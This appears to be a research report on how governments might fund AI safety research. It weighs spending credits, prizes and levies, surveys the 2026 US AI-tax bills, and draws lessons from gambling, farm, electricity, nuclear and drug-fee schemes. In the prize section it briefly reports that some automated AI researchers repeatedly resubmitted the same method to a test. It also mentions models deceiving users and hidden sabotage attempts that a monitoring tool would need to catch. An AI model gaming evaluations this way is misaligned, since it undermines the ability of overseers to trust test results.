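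Outside estimates of AI companies' spending generally don't separate safety from other research and development. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. The research group Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it relies on press reports that don't allow it to separate staff costs.

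Even the developers may lack the records an inspector would want. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale describes its computing power as a single pool, assessed "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6 percent figure for safety comes from one week of work, which staff labelled as best they could. A law could require labels on every job, and inspectors could check a random sample against the code and results. That would make false labels riskier, but inspectors would still have to decide how to treat work with two purposes.

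Counting computing power would also favour research that uses many chips. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of computing power doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it. If one developer spent $10 million on researchers and another spent $10 million on chips, a rule based on computing power would reward mainly the second. Such a rule is better suited to setting a minimum share for large experiments than to crediting all safety work.

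### Publication and independent review

Paying only for published research would exclude routine product testing that a developer wanted to keep private. Haykel argues that publication also gives outsiders a simple way to judge whether a credit is producing meaningful research. The US Treasury and the tax authority would set the standards for publications, with advice from agencies such as NIST.

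A paper is poor evidence of what the research cost. A developer could spend $200,000 on a published study and claim $2 million for it by adding the salaries of people who mostly worked on products. Paying a fixed sum for each paper would avoid that but encourage developers to split one result across several papers. Publication doesn't solve the problem of dual-purpose research either, since a paper on human feedback may help rivals build more capable models.

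Counts of publications can also mislead. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of each company's published research that concerned safety, and found a clear fall at Anthropic. The post cautions that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its capability teams publish more. In that case, a fee based on the published share would have risen even though the company had not cut its safety work.

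Independent reviewers can look at records that a company won't publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers could not check much of the evidence, so they had to trust METR's judgement. The review covered risks, and an audit of spending would also need access to payrolls, project plans and computing records.

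Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures that include how Anthropic allocates computing power. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic's tax bill doesn't depend on what the evaluators find. Reviewers whose decisions were worth millions of dollars to a developer would face more pressure, so the government should choose and pay them.

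Penalties can make up for limited inspection if reviewers recognise false claims. Suppose a false claim saves a developer $1 million and reviewers examine one project in ten. If they always recognise a false claim, a fine of more than $9 million on top of repayment makes cheating unprofitable. If they miss half of the false claims they examine, the fine has to exceed $19 million. A court might hesitate to impose such a fine over a project that reasonable experts could classify either way. Reviewers will therefore be better at stopping false claims for invented projects than for product testing that has some real safety value.

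### Paying for results

A government that offers a prize doesn't need to know what the research cost. It could offer $100 million for a method that stops a model from deceiving its users and pay only if the method passes a test, so a developer would earn nothing by relabelling other spending as safety research.

With a prize, the difficulty is designing the test. One test in Ren and colleagues' study measured whether models avoid common misconceptions, and a developer could win a prize based on it simply by training a larger model. The government could instead give every competitor the same model, check that the winning method leaves the model's general abilities intact, and keep the final test secret. It would also have to limit the number of attempts, or people competing for $100 million could keep resubmitting the same method, as some of Anthropic's automated researchers did.

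A prize also has to compensate competitors for the risk of failure. Suppose an attempt costs $30 million, has a 20 percent chance of success, and, if it succeeds, produces a method worth $10 million to the developer's own business. The prize must be at least $140 million for the developer to break even on average. Only organizations that can afford to lose $30 million would enter, which excludes most universities. Several developers might also pay for the same research when only one can win.

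Under an advance commitment, a funder promises to pay for a product that meets a stated standard, and pays as people use it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries on these terms. Manufacturers were already developing suitable vaccines, so the programme is stronger evidence that advance commitments can expand production than that they can start new research.

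For AI, a government could promise the inventor of a monitoring tool $20 million for each of five frontier developers that installed it, if the tool caught a set share of hidden sabotage attempts in a test. The inventor would gain from sharing the tool, whereas an ordinary credit pays the same whether or not anyone else uses the research. The government would have to confirm that developers were running the tool on their real systems, because two companies could otherwise agree to install each other's useless tools and collect the money.

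Neither method suits research into dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, because the government could not describe the winning result beforehand. Someone has to fund that work based on the proposal and the people doing it, as grantmakers do now.

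## Whether governments would spend an AI levy on safety research: laws and bills so far

A levy on AI developers would pay for safety research only if lawmakers spent the money on it, and so far they have mostly proposed other uses. The main AI taxes put forward in the US Congress in 2026 would fund jobs, retraining and payments to households. A few other charges would fund regulators. An opinion article suggests funding safety research, and one bill is about safety research but does not propose a levy.

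### Jobs and payments to households

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. A company would pay either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever was larger. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

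The 3 percent charge would usually be larger, because the token charge exceeds it only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its sales. That could happen at a developer that uses its own models heavily, but it is unclear whether those tokens would count. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax on the tokens a company processes, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes a tax on the tokens it sells.

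Three percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $115 billion would be about $3.45 billion a year, before any exemptions. All of the tax would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, non-profits and schools to hire people for work such as child care, housing and local news. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year for AI research, twice what CAISI received in fiscal year 2026, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics would spend it on studying how AI affects work, not on safety research.

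Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would take shares instead of cash. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as introduced on 18 June. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. The text in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company to issue new shares until the government owned half of it, so a company with 100 million shares would give the government another 100 million. A company that later issued more stock would have to give the government an equal number of shares, although press reports call this a one-time tax.

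The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund each year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for every American. The money would go towards direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would probably make the companies less valuable, so the fund would be smaller.

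The Sanders bill could still increase safety research without giving out grants. A public commission would manage the fund and appoint directors to each company's board. Those directors would have to promote public safety even at the expense of profits. The commission would own half of every large developer, so it would benefit when one developer's safety method helped the others, much like the single insurer that Trout proposes. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. Courts would have to decide whether this restriction ruled out a joint research programme.

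Several senators want to tax data centres. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on data centres' gross revenue but has not set the rate, and that Ruben Gallego proposes 10 percent. Some of the revenue from Wyden's tax would help workers who lose their jobs to AI. His draft would also deny data-centre investments the existing research tax credit, which could make data centres more expensive to use, including for safety experiments.

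Mark Warner has proposed stopping most data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment immediately. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) puts the revenue at $29.9 billion over ten years. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Warner has also proposed a fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their workers, financed through data-centre depreciation.

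Developers' own proposals have similar aims. The Sanders bill quotes OpenAI's plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. It also quotes Anthropic's plan for a sovereign wealth fund, meant to influence how the industry behaves as well as share its wealth. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a token tax.

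Even a proposal to collect the money first and plan the spending later leaves out safety research. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that nobody yet knows which workers will need help or what kind. He would keep the money in a separate fund that the government could use only to support displaced workers.

### A European levy for culture

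Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a levy that his own company would have to pay. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, all companies that sell or run AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, would pay a share of their revenue. The money would go to a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. In return, developers would get protection from liability for training on material they found online.

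That protection gives developers a reason to support the levy. Lawmakers could offer similar protection for a research levy, such as a limit on damages after an accident, but developers would then have less reason to prevent accidents. Mensch's levy could appeal to cultural organisations that hope to receive the money. Individual creators have more reason to object, because most want payment for the use of their own work and the fund wouldn't provide it. The European Parliament has recommended fair payment for creators and opposes letting developers train on everything in exchange for a flat fee.

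### Fees for oversight

Lawmakers have gone further with fees that pay for regulators. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, lets the state's financial regulator charge large frontier developers to fund the office that will supervise them. Fees like these would fund research only if the law made research part of the regulator's job.

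Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House of Representatives in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's account of his plans for Congress includes independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, but no fee on developers.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), one of the main federal safety bills, would require developers of the most powerful models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If developers paid for these reviews, as companies pay their financial auditors, the government wouldn't need a levy to fund evaluation. But each reviewer would then depend on income from a company it reviews.

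The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about that much each year, and some of the money could have paid for safety research.

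Critics of the draft worried about enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it. A supervisory fee could pay for those workers, and it would be easier to justify to developers than a research levy because the cost of inspecting each company is fairly easy to measure.

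Jacobs, a sponsor of the token tax, is also working on a safety bill with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The announcement does not mention a levy or money for research.

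### Where safety research appears

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, lists possible taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, along with general tax reforms. Besides raising revenue, the taxes are meant to make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit corporate power. Safety research does not appear in the list or among the stated aims.

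The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) groups the options for Congress by three goals: distributing income more fairly, addressing AI's harms and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. A tax on harms could cover catastrophic risk even if none of the revenue went to safety research.

The Asset's opinion article *Taxing AI to serve public good* includes safety research among the possible uses of an earmarked AI tax, along with electricity grids, education technology, worker training, open-source models and mental health. Safety research would therefore compete with these other causes, some of which have many more potential supporters.

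Representative Kevin Kiley's bill, H.R. 6402, concentrates on safety research. According to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), the National Academy of Sciences would write principles for AI research and then propose a grant programme, with a budget and timetable, within a year. Congress would still have to fund the programme. Kiley introduced the bill in December 2025, and AIP's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) lists no co-sponsors or further progress.

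### Why safety research has no levy

One explanation is that no large, organised group is asking for levy money to go to safety research. Unions representing teachers and public employees support Casar's jobs bill, and their members could benefit from its grants. By contrast, many of the people who would benefit from safety research can't vote in American elections. Ramzanali cites a poll, published by an advocacy group, in which 69 percent of working-class voters favoured taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money to support those workers. The question was about workers, so the poll doesn't show how voters would respond to a levy for safety research.

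But members of Congress who want to tax AI also worry about its dangers. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI safety caucus. Much of the support for safety in Congress has gone into bans, audits and penalties. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence altogether may also see little reason to pay for research on making it safe.

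The other explanation is that safety research is cheap enough to fund from general taxation. The table shows $500 million of research a year, the best total in the earlier five-developer example, as a share of several public sums. One of these is the $8.75 billion for the National Science Foundation in the fiscal year 2026 spending package, which *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

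| Source of money | Amount a year | Share needed for $500 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's tax on OpenAI and Anthropic, at 3 percent of revenue | $3.45 billion | 14% |
| Warner's change to data-centre deductions | $3 billion | 17% |
| Sanders's fund, on his estimate | $350 billion | 0.14% |
| National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | 6% |

This explanation fits Britain fairly well, since Britain funds AISI from general taxation, but it does not fit the United States. Even $100 million a year for CAISI would be small compared with the science budget. Low cost can explain why Congress has not created a levy, but not why it has spent so little on CAISI from the money it already has.

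General taxation is also an uncertain source of money. The Trump administration asked for deep cuts to federal science spending in fiscal year 2026, but Congress largely rejected them. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration's fiscal year 2027 budget again proposed cutting the National Science Foundation.

The lack of organised demand therefore explains the American bills better than low cost does. Supporters of a research levy might do better to ask for a small share of a tax that other groups already want. A tenth of Casar's tax would provide $345 million a year, more than thirty times CAISI's 2026 budget. The unions and other groups backing the bill would have to accept a tenth less for jobs, or a slightly higher tax rate.

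Any AI levy faces serious obstacles in the next Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, though some tax measures can pass with a simple majority. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. A research levy would probably have to go through both the tax committees and the committees that oversee science. The House has already sent the token tax to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders oppose a single panel on AI because they want to keep their own powers. Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Mayer Brown adds that newly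 elected Democrats disagree about how to handle data centres. Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove data centres' tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax. Some Republicans also want to remove the tax breaks, but Warner already wants to spend the proceeds on workers.

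## Whether research levies work: the record in other industries

No AI developer pays a research levy yet, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other industries. British gambling companies, Australian farmers, American electricity companies and American drug makers have all paid into shared funds for research, waste disposal or regulation.

| Scheme | Who pays | Charge | Money raised |
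|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's gambling levy | Licensed gambling operators | 0.1 to 1.1% of the previous year's stakes minus winnings, for most operators | Just under £120 million in the first year |
| Australia's rural research corporations | Farmers, with matching public money | A rate for each industry | Hundreds of millions of Australian dollars a year |
| US Electric Power Research Institute | Electricity companies that choose to join | Membership fees | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the early 1990s |
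| US Nuclear Waste Fund | Nuclear power companies | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour until 2014 | About $750 million a year |
| US drug user fees | Drug companies | A fee for each application and a yearly fee for each product | More than $1 billion a year |

The gambling and farm levies most closely resemble what supporters of an AI research levy want. The electricity institute shows what happens when payment is voluntary, the nuclear fund shows what can happen to earmarked money, and the drug fees show how payment affects a regulator.

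### From donations to a levy in British gambling

Until 2025, Great Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, required operators to give money every year towards research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm. But it had no power to set the amount, and the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) says that many operators did not pay their fair share. Most of the money went through the charity GambleAware, whose target was £10 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the industry's gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out).

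In 2018/19, 64 percent of operators contributed, according to the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy*. The following year, ten companies gave 63 percent of the money. The median donation was £250, and some operators gave £10. The board calls this free riding, but small donations don't necessarily show it, because an operator with a yield of £250,000 met the target of 0.1 percent of yield in full by giving £250. The operators that gave nothing are stronger evidence of free riding, although the board's count may include some whose trade association donated for them.

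In 2020 the four largest gambling operators promised to raise their donations from 0.25 percent of their yield to 1 percent over four years. In 2023/24 they gave £46.6 million of the £49.5 million that GambleAware received. A few large companies can therefore give a lot of money voluntarily. But the government was reviewing gambling law for most of that period, and the prospect of a levy may have made them more generous.

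The compulsory levy began in April 2025. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1 percent of their yield, casinos and betting shops 0.5 percent, and bingo halls 0.2 percent. The government set a higher rate for online operators because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and because shops cost more to run.

It considered treating the four largest operators separately but dropped the idea. Mergers or sales could have changed which companies were the largest, and the four would have paid more because they had earlier chosen to give more. A law that named the leading AI developers would have the same faults. New Zealand ties the charge more closely to harm. Its rate for each part of the gambling industry depends partly on how many people seek help for that kind of gambling, a crude version of a risk-based fee.

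British ministers decided roughly how much they wanted to raise before setting the final rates. Their first proposed rates would have raised about £84 million, so they increased them slightly to raise £90–100 million. They based that target on what comparable services cost in other areas of health, and admitted they lacked the evidence to say how much was needed. The levy raised almost a fifth more than the top of that range. In December, Murray (2025), a minister at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, told Parliament that the first year had brought in just under £120 million, subject to final checks. About 83 percent of it came from online and other remote operators (Murray 2025, *Gambling*).

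The increase in funding is less than £120 million because the levy replaced the donations. It is about £70 million compared with the £49.5 million that GambleAware received in 2023/24. The charity also received £33.5 million that year from settlements with operators that had broken the rules. Including that money, the increase is about £37 million, though the settlements were never meant to be regular funding.

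Research gets 20 percent of the gambling levy, prevention 30 percent and treatment 50 percent. The regulations that created the levy do not fix these shares, so a later government could change them without replacing the regulations. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025/26. That is a fifth of about £110 million, so the government may have divided the money after deductions.

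Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, which expects to spend £20–25 million a year until 2030. By the time UKRI launched a national research centre led by four universities, it had also funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and four fellowships in government. The Gambling Commission budgeted another £2.8 million of levy money for its own research in 2026/27.

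Much of this research would probably not have happened without the levy, because public funders had paid for so little before. The Advisory Board counted 22 gambling studies funded by the research councils since 2006, compared with 540 on alcohol. It is too early to know whether the new research will reduce gambling harm. Murray (2026) said in *Gambling* in March that DCMS expected to publish its first annual report on the spending that summer, and the government's first formal review is due by 2030.

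AI safety research also relies on voluntary funding from a few companies, which decide how much to give. Britain's experience with its gambling levy suggests that a government can replace such funding with a levy in a few years. The administration would be harder to copy, because gambling operators already needed a licence and reported their yield to a regulator that could collect the levy. Few countries have a comparable licence for AI developers. Researchers can also learn a lot about gambling by interviewing gamblers, whereas some AI safety research is impossible unless a developer gives outsiders access to its models.

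### Australian farmers and matching money

Australia has 15 rural research and development corporations, most of which serve one industry, such as wool, grain or wine. Farmers pay a levy when they sell their produce. The industry proposes the rate, and in some industries the farmers vote on it. In 2021, for example, wool growers voted to keep their levy at 1.5 percent of the sale price. Part of the levy goes to marketing.

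The government matches a corporation's spending on eligible research dollar for dollar, usually up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's output. An industry that produces A$2 billion a year can therefore get up to A$10 million in public money. The levy stops farmers from free riding on their neighbours, and the match is meant to account for benefits to the wider public.

Evaluations of the research have found high returns. A 2010 evaluation published by the council that represents the corporations reported benefits of A$10.51 for each dollar after 25 years. The corporations depend on the funding, so they have an interest in such a result. The government's own agricultural economists, at ABARES, later estimated that each dollar of rural research returned almost A$8 to farmers over ten years. That estimate covers agricultural research in general, so not all of the return came from the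 corporations' research.

High returns do not show that the public money was necessary, because farmers would have good reason to pay for research that earned them ten times what it cost. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made this objection in its 2011 inquiry, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*. It supported keeping the system but concluded that a significant part of the public money had gone to research that farmers had good financial reasons to fund themselves. It recommended halving the limit on matching to 0.25 percent of output over ten years and setting up a new body for research with wider public benefits. The government kept the 0.5 percent limit.

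The same combination could work for AI developers. In the earlier five-developer example, the developers as a group would choose $50 million of research if they paid the full cost, and $100 million if the government matched every dollar. That is only a fifth of the best total, because the developers would still ignore most of the benefit to the public. The Productivity Commission had the same worry about farmers.

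Australian wheat growers lose little when a neighbour also plants a better variety, because both sell into a world market. AI developers compete directly for customers and may not want to fund a method that helps a rival catch up. If five companies voted on the levy rate, each would also have far more influence over it than any single farmer has.

### American electricity companies before and after competition

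The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began as an alternative to a levy. In the early 1970s, after a series of blackouts, US senators proposed a federal research programme funded by a charge on electricity. The industry responded by founding EPRI, which companies could join voluntarily.

For about two decades the arrangement worked well. Most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by sharing research with a company in another state. State regulators usually let companies recover their membership fees from customers, so a company that chose to free ride by staying out would have saved its customers money but earned little more for its shareholders.

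That changed in the 1990s, when federal and state governments began opening the industry to competition. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *Changes in Electricity-Related R&D Funding* (1996) that electricity companies' research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996. Research managers told the auditors that they were shifting from long-term, shared work to short projects that would help their own companies compete. EPRI's income also fell. It began letting members pay only for the programmes they wanted, which made membership more attractive but left research of general value with fewer sponsors.

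Competition was probably only part of the cause. Companies also expected to lose the guarantee that they would recover their costs at about the same time, and would have looked for savings even without a new rival. Still, the decline suggests that voluntary funding is most secure among companies that do not compete. AI developers have competed from the start, so it is not surprising that the Frontier Model Forum's shared fund has raised only just over $10 million.

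EPRI's early success would be hard to repeat in AI, because no regulator guarantees that a developer can charge its customers for research. But AI developers might still fund research voluntarily if Congress came close to passing a levy. Electricity companies created EPRI when they faced a credible threat of a compulsory charge, and British gambling companies increased their donations in similar circumstances. The electricity companies' contributions fell after their circumstances changed, so a government that accepted a voluntary fund would need some way to respond if contributions fell.

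### A nuclear fund that the government did not spend

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American nuclear power companies paid 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. The charge was easy to measure and raised about $750 million a year.

The department never opened a permanent disposal site. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state fought the project for decades. The Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. When the fee ended in 2014, the fund held around $30 billion, including interest.

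Budget rules had also discouraged Congress from spending the money. A presidential panel, the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, explained in 2012 that the fees automatically counted as income, reducing the federal deficit. But Congress had to approve spending from the fund every year, and that spending counted towards the limit on ordinary government programmes. A lawmaker who wanted to spend $500 million more on nuclear waste therefore had to find $500 million of cuts elsewhere, even though the companies had already paid. In practice, the government lent itself the unspent fees by investing them in its own bonds.

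The companies sued over the broken promise and won billions of dollars in damages, paid by taxpayers rather than from the fund. Utility regulators joined them in a separate challenge to the fee. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not keep charging the fee without a usable estimate of disposal costs. The department had offered a range from a deficit of trillions of dollars to a surplus of trillions. The department set the fee to zero in May 2014.

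An AI research levy could run into the same budget rules unless lawmakers let the research agency spend the money without annual approval, as some federal programmes can. Lawmakers should also be careful about requiring officials to prove that the rate matches the need, because estimates of how much safety research is worth funding are about as uncertain as the department's estimate of disposal costs. A rate written into the law would be easier to defend in court.

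Other parts of the failure are less likely to recur. Nuclear waste needed a single, very expensive site that nobody wanted nearby, so one state's opposition could stop the whole project. A research fund can give grants to hundreds of projects in many states, and universities would compete for them. Developers that paid for research in general would also have no contract for a particular service, so they would have no similar claim for damages.

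### Drug companies that pay for their own reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In the 1980s and early 1990s it had too few staff, and companies often waited more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in the first year and more than $4 million by fiscal year 2025. These are supervisory fees because they pay for reviewing drugs, not discovering them.

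The reviews became much faster. In a 2002 report on user fees, the General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. For safety reasons, companies withdrew 3.10 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Within the second period, the rate rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34 percent for those approved in 1997–2000. These percentages represent few drugs, so a handful of withdrawals could account for much of the change.

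Patients also benefit from getting a good drug sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 years at most, even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew to the fees.

The deadlines may still have affected decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data behind this result. If the result is right, the harm came from the deadlines that the industry received in exchange for its money, and a fee without a deadline might not have the same effect.

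Payment has also given companies influence over how the FDA works. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Patient groups, which do not pay the fees, have some say. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, which companies had less reason to want than quick reviews. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and removed most of the rest in 2007.

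The FDA may collect drug fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a set level, adjusted for inflation. A similar condition would suit an AI research levy well, because it would stop a government from using the levy to replace money it already gave to bodies such as CAISI.

But American drug companies accept the fees because they cannot sell a drug without approval and earn more when approval comes sooner. AI developers can usually release a model without waiting for a regulator, so a faster review would be worth little to them. They would have less reason to support a fee, though also less opportunity to demand review deadlines in return.

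### Whether public money adds to private research

Studies in many industries have examined whether companies cut their own research when the government pays for some of it. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results and found that 11 pointed to such cuts. These findings were more common in studies of individual companies (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). One reason may be that a grant to one company can help others, which a study of the recipient alone would miss.

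Early studies often compared companies that received grants with companies that did not, but officials tend to choose companies that would have done more research anyway. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 later studies and allowed for differences in their methods. They rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private research but found no substantial extra private spending either. This implies that a $1 million grant leads to roughly $1 million more research.

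Some public research draws in private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied rich countries over several decades, mainly using changes in defence research. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. But defence contractors could expect the government to buy what they developed, and few safety researchers have that prospect.

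These averages are more encouraging than the five-developer example, in which public money replaced private money dollar for dollar until the developers stopped contributing. Real companies seem to cut their own spending much less. The result for AI would depend on which research the fund paid for, since a developer can't cut research it never planned to do.

A levy on AI developers could also reduce voluntary giving, as the levy on British gambling did. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed the gambling industry's donations, decided to close by 31 March 2026 when public bodies took over the funding, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2025). OpenAI might likewise stop giving to Britain's Alignment Project if it had to pay a British research levy. Officials should subtract such losses when they estimate how much research a levy adds.

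Higher pay can also absorb some of the money. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that more federal research spending raised the salaries of American scientists and engineers, because few more were available to hire. He concluded that ordinary estimates of how much research such spending buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If employers already spend $1 billion a year on safety researchers' pay, and a new $500 million fund raises salaries by 15 percent, the existing researchers will cost another $150 million for the same work. This is another reason for a research fund to grow gradually.

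### Whether industry money bends the results

The best evidence of bias comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may choose comparisons that favour their product or leave bad results unpublished, though part of the difference could arise because they sponsor trials of products that already look promising.

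In these studies, the company usually chose the project as well as paying for it. A levy separates the two decisions. Under the British system, bookmakers have to pay whether or not they like the research, and UKRI picks the projects. Nobody has yet compared the results of levy-funded gambling research with those of older research funded by donations, so the assumption that this separation removes the bias is untested.

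Donors had more control under the voluntary system. According to the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, the trade body for the largest operators had promised £100 million to one committee, but in June 2020 it pledged the money to GambleAware instead. Some weeks later, the trade body said the committee would receive £100,000. GambleAware insisted that the industry had no influence over its work. The Advisory Board described a perception of industry control but did not show that donors had changed any results.

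That perception was harmful in itself. The NHS ended its arrangements with organisations that took money directly from gambling companies, and some researchers refused the funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* (2023). Some AI safety researchers may likewise prefer not to depend on a developer whose models they criticise. A public fund could therefore attract researchers whom developers could not hire or sponsor with the same amount of money.

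Past industry donations can also affect who gets levy money. LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complains that officials turned down some newer, independent charities for prevention grants, citing unspecified problems with eligibility or financial checks. It says established charities passed more easily because years of industry donations had given them healthy reserves. The article gives one side of a dispute over prevention, not research, but the mechanism is plausible. An AI research fund that favoured applicants with long records and secure finances could end up favouring groups that developers had already supported.

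Industry money can influence a regulator even when no company decides what the regulator does. The FDA's fees came with deadlines and regular negotiations, and the agency would have to lay off reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse. An AI regulator funded equally by five companies might worry about losing a fifth of its income whenever it angered one of them. A compulsory charge with a rate fixed in law would reduce that risk, since a developer could not withhold payment in protest.

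Excluding developers from grant decisions would not reduce their control over their own models. A company could still give generous access to researchers whose work it liked and very little to its critics. The government could prevent some of this by requiring developers to give the same access to every project the levy funded, with security checks where the work was sensitive.
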